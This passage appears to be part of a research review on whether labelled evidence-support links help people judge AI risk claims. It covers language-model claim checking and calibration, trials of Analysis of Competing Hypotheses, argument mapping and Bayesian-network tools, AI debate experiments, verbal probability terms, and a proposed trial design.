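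Judged against Anthropic's experiments, the label "overstated" would suit the earlier claim that alignment training *usually* carries over to new situations. A curator would still need to record a direction, because results that don't prove a broad claim may still make it more probable. The curator could reasonably record both "overstated" and "supports, weakly".

A language model had trouble with the same distinctions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 482 claims using a summary of each paper's methods and results, and two other students checked 40 of them using the same summaries. Both students agreed with nine of the 12 "supported" labels they checked, but none of the 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels had both students' agreement. Liao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

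Semnani and colleagues got a similar result when they used an AI system to search for contradictions in Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of 700 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those. The samples are small and neither system used the newest models, but the results suggest that curators with limited time should check a machine's negative labels first.

### How well current models judge support

The best current systems do very well on some tests. *SciTrue* (2026) reports a score of 96.2% on the development set of SciClaimEval, a scientific claim-checking contest, for a combination of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. It also reports that the order of the released items revealed the correct labels, and corrects for this. High scores on such tests need checking for similar leaks.

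Performance can fall sharply when the evidence is poor. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 real-world claims under three conditions.

| Evidence given to the model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Evidence chosen by the benchmark's makers | 87% |
| None | 81% |
| Results of a simple keyword search | 38% |

The model did much worse with the search results than with no evidence, possibly because it correctly judged the results inconclusive while the answer key was about the claim itself. Its 81% accuracy without evidence also shows that it could get most verdicts right from its training alone. A curator who asks whether a *particular* study supports a claim could therefore easily get the model's verdict on the claim instead.

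Models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, gave several models 565 claims, each with the abstract of a paper. GPT-5.4, much like scite's classifier, was too cautious and labelled a third of the supported claims "not enough information". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too decisive and gave the label "supports" to a third of the cases that lacked enough information. The older GPT-4 was the most balanced of the three.

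Sadeghi and colleagues' system uses this caution by treating "not enough information" as a prompt to search the full paper, so an overcautious label adds some time but needn't cause an error. The system was right on 86.7% of the 91 test cases, 4.5 percentage points better than the best model that read only abstracts. That is a difference of about four cases.

A model may give a correct label for a bad reason. In a small check in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), three models rejected most of a set of incorrect claims. GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers in 65% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7's in 28% and Qwen3-32B's in 12%. This matters if a database stores the model's explanation, because readers will use it to decide which objections would undermine the link.

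#### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

Many systems ask the model how confident it is, as the Longterm Wiki does for its source checks. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 was usually more confident when it was right, though its stated confidence didn't always match its accuracy. Confidence scores can help a curator decide which labels to check first, but readers shouldn't take them literally.

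The most detailed test of how models weigh evidence comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses such as "this drug makes this gene less active in these cancer cells". The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one estimated again how likely the hypothesis was to be true. The researchers knew the right answer from an experiment they had held back from the models.

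GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were tested on two skills. The first was ranking, measured by how often a model gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. GPT-5.6-sol did so 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second was how close the probabilities were to the truth, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared error. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the hypothesis is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

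Part of the problem was that the models' probabilities were too low overall. The researchers had made half of the hypotheses true, so if a model gave most such hypotheses a low probability, its probabilities would be too low on this test even if they were right for biology in general. To avoid this, the researchers also measured how far each new result changed a model's probability, which gives the likelihood ratio the model had in effect assigned to the result.

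On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting results and changed it little after inconclusive ones. But the models changed their probabilities by more than the results justified. The order in which they saw the results also affected their probabilities, although the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. For a database, this suggests that a model's judgement of the direction of evidence is more trustworthy than its judgement of the strength.

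Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model on tens of thousands of these cases, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Its best version ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.18. A simpler method is to adjust a model's stated probabilities using cases with known answers, without retraining it. This made the probabilities almost as well calibrated as the trained model's, but it couldn't improve the ranking.

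When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it still gave probabilities of about the right size, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. A model trained on biology would probably have at least as much trouble with AI risk. To find out how far to trust such a model, curators would need their own set of links with known directions. They could build one most easily from narrow claims about test results, because later tests can show whether those claims were right.

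## Experiments on users: whether recorded links improve judgment

Even correctly labelled links may not help the people who read them. The closest evidence comes from intelligence analysis, teaching and fact-checking, where researchers have compared people who see or draw such links with people who don't.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. ACH users draw a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They remove items that fit every explanation equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings for each explanation and rank first the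 one whose total is closest to zero.

Suppose an analyst wants to explain why Sift, the fictional hiring program, rejected more of the applications with women's names in a test.

| Evidence | Sift is biased | The women's applications arrived late | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference was far larger than chance usually produces | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Server logs show that all the applications arrived on the same morning | 0 | −2 | 0 |
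| A smaller repeat of the test found no difference | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sift learned from past decisions that favoured men | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−2** |

Bias comes first, but the 2 in the last row of evidence did not affect that ranking. If nobody had checked the server logs, late arrival would have a total of 0 and come first, even with no evidence that an application was late. ACH can therefore favour an explanation simply because nobody has investigated it, much like the attack graphs described earlier.

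Each cell resembles a support link with a direction and a strength, but "consistent" is vaguer than "supports". Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH doesn't define "consistent". Some analysts might take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, others how probable the explanation is given the evidence, and others just how well the two seem to match.

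Analysts can also use the same scale differently. Suppose two analysts agree that five items count slightly against one explanation and that three items count somewhat more against another. Both enter −1 for each of the five. The first analyst enters −2 for each of the three, so the totals are −5 and −6. The second reserves −2 for damning evidence and enters −1 for each of the three, so the totals are −5 and −3. They agree about the evidence but rank the explanations in opposite orders. A database would have the same problem if its users rated strength on a scale with undefined levels.

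#### Trials with analysts

In 2000, Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Most later trials have not found these advantages.

In a 2018 trial that Karvetski and Mandel worked on, 50 British intelligence analysts had to judge which of four tribes a person belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were within each one, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities, assuming the characteristics were independent. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just learned ACH and had to use it. The rest could work however they liked.

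| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence that ACH didn't help accuracy than that it did harm. Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. The analysts were fairly new, averaging 14 months in the job.

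The last row is the most relevant to databases. Going through the evidence item by item made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate. The ACH scoring rule may explain this, because it discards much of what the analysts noticed.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished answers worked better. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Part of this improvement is automatic, since averaging random guesses also reduces their error. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it can't do for random guesses. Averaging the answers of just three people achieved most of the reduction in error, and a database could have three people judge each of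 its most important links.

Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates a made-up criminal investigation in which the evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. This design addressed a possible objection from defenders of ACH, that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. The case had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's conclusions were consistent with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH users did no better than people without a set method. They also tended to rate evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one of them, a mistake that would turn "neither" into "supports" in a database. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, unlike the language models in the biology experiments, which changed theirs too much.

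Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which two clues always went together, so the second added nothing. ACH users tended to rate them as two independent pieces of evidence, especially when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row for each item may encourage this because every row looks like new evidence, and a list of support links has the same layout.

Swapping the table's rows and columns may change how people use it. In a British experiment with 161 students and university staff, most people who saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, relied on supporting evidence alone, while most who saw them as rows considered the evidence against each hypothesis. However, when 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets used the column version, only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The column layout may therefore mislead professionals much less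 than students, and a public database will have both kinds of reader.

#### The defenders' reply

In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson replies that critics who look for better accuracy misunderstand the main purpose of structured techniques, which is to make reasoning clear enough for others to check. A commander can see which assumptions an assessment rests on, and reviewers can later learn from its mistakes. Gustafson also suggests that such techniques may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French and German governments didn't. That is weak evidence, since the countries' agencies surely differed in other ways, including their sources.

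*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives some evidence of a benefit other than accuracy. It reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though some of them didn't make their assumptions or logic clear. But analysts may have chosen these techniques for questions that had more possible outcomes to begin with.

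Gustafson's argument suits a database rather well, because other people can correct a recorded link, which they can't do with a private hunch. But the argument depends on someone checking the links. The ACH trials measured the conclusions of the people who filled in the table, but didn't test whether a second person could use the table to find their mistakes.

### Argument maps and Bayesian networks

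Argument mapping has produced larger gains, mostly in teaching. Tim van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne spent one semester teaching students to diagram arguments on a computer. The students' scores on a standard test of critical thinking rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above nearly 80% of the class's original scores. But a rise between tests may include improvement that would have happened anyway.

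Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) compared first-year students in a Princeton University seminar, who repeatedly mapped arguments from real texts, with other students. The seminar students improved more on reasoning questions like those in the American law school admission test, with an effect of 0.71 standard deviations. The effect on essays was 0.87, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers didn't assign students at random, so those in the seminar may have been keener to improve.

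These courses combined diagrams with many hours of practice and feedback, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Van Gelder's team based its course on the idea that reasoning improves with deliberate practice, and treated the software mainly as a way to provide that practice. Training can also help without diagrams. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability judgment improved the accuracy of political forecasts by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments, and that practice improved accuracy largely independently of the training.

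A visitor who only looks at a finished map gets no practice drawing links, so the teaching studies are more relevant to curators, who may draw hundreds. Even curators might not improve unless somebody tells them which of their links were wrong.

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is software that groups use to build Bayesian networks. Members first work alone, then compare and revise their networks, and the software calculates the probabilities. In a 2020 experiment by Kevin Korb and colleagues, 25 teams used BARD and 58 people worked alone with ordinary office software. On three probability problems, the BARD teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals.

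That difference is very large, but the BARD users also had teammates, special training and a template for their reports, which may have contributed. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who built networks in BARD on their own did about 0.8 standard deviations better than a comparison group, so teamwork can't explain all of the difference.

One plausible reason BARD helped and ACH didn't is that BARD uses the rules of probability to combine the links people enter, while ACH adds up the negative ratings. The problems used to test BARD also had answers that the researchers could calculate, unlike most AI risk claims.

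### Showing readers a verdict, the evidence or both sides

Most users of a database will only read its links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied 208 such readers, recruited online. Each reader saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two documents the reader could click to open. Some readers also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. Readers then had to accept the verdict or ask for more research.

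Readers overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. But those who had a written explanation used the documents less, turning to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations. A short reason beside a support link could also make readers less likely to open the source, especially those who most need to check it.

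Because every reader could open the documents, the study doesn't show that the documents made people more accurate. What people call useful may also differ from what helps them. In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues asked only whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to make people consider the AI's verdict.

Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, which is a good reason for designers to put the relevant passage on the same page as the label. Readers also wanted to know where the documents came from. They tried to work out how reliable the sources were even though the researchers had hidden them.

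*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge claims better when they hear both sides. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Participants could question the AI in both kinds of session.

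| Measure | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Correct after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |

Debate was clearly better than a single adviser overall. Its advantage was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for sceptics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. People who had heard a debate did only slightly better than that, and people who had heard one adviser did much worse.

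The single adviser's poor result depends on how often it was wrong. People ended up correct 84% of the time when the adviser was correct and 37% when it was wrong, as calculated from the figures Rahman and colleagues give for each kind of session. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with it than with the debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time.

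If a database's labels are usually right, showing a single "supports" may lead more readers to the right answer than showing two opposing arguments of equal length. But readers have little protection when the label is wrong. In the experiment, about half of the participants who started with the right answer gave it up after an adviser argued against it. Showing the label with the best objection might combine the advantages of both approaches, though the experiment didn't test this.

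### Words and numbers

Readers also have to understand words such as "strong" and "probably". David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from the IPCC's climate reports expressed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, they tended to give "very likely" (at least 90%) too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one.

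Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought people's answers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar across 17 languages. In an earlier American experiment by Budescu's group, people who could look up the official definitions still misread the words, and numbers inside the sentence worked better. A glossary on a separate page of a database will therefore probably not be enough.

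Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues conclude that the agencies' usual verbal probabilities are ineffective and recommend trying numbers wherever feasible.

A curator who can't justify an exact likelihood ratio could combine words with a range, as in "moderate support (this evidence is 3 to 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false)". The curator's confidence in the label needs separate wording, such as "70% sure that this is support". Budescu's experiments tested probabilities of events, so they don't show whether people understand likelihood ratios equally well.

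### The missing trial

No trial seems to have compared formats for support links on AI risk claims. A good trial would need claims that the researchers already know to be true or false, such as "this model will solve at least half of the tasks in a new hacking test". The researchers could withhold the test result from participants and give them the model's earlier scores, reports of similar models and some irrelevant material. About half of the claims should be true.

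Real curators would label the evidence beforehand without knowing the answers, so some of their labels would be wrong in realistic ways and their confidence would sometimes be misplaced. If every label were correct, the trial would show only that people can follow good advice. All participants would see the same evidence, each in one of four formats assigned at random.

| Format | What participants see with each evidence item |
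|---|---|
| Plain list | No label |
| Direction | "Supports", "challenges" or "neither" |
| Direction and strength | The direction, and how far the item should change their belief |
| Full link | The direction, the strength and the curator's label confidence |

Each format adds one field to the one above it, so comparing neighbouring formats would show what that field contributes. All participants should get the same training, because otherwise differences could come from practice, as they might have in the mapping courses.

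Participants would give a probability for each claim before and after seeing the evidence. The main measure would be the Brier score, but the researchers should also count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one and how often they open the sources. The most informative cases would be links whose recorded direction is wrong. If showing a label's confidence helps, people who see "55% sure" should be more likely to check those links and less likely to be misled.

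The trial wouldn't have to be very large. It would need roughly 700 independent judgements for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 63% to 70%, about the gain from debate. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, 1,100 judgements would be safer, or about 90 people for each format if everyone judges 12 claims.

A separate experiment could randomly give half of the curators a field for recording their confidence in each label. Comparing the two groups' speed and errors would show whether the field makes curators more careful about the direction of evidence or only slows them down.
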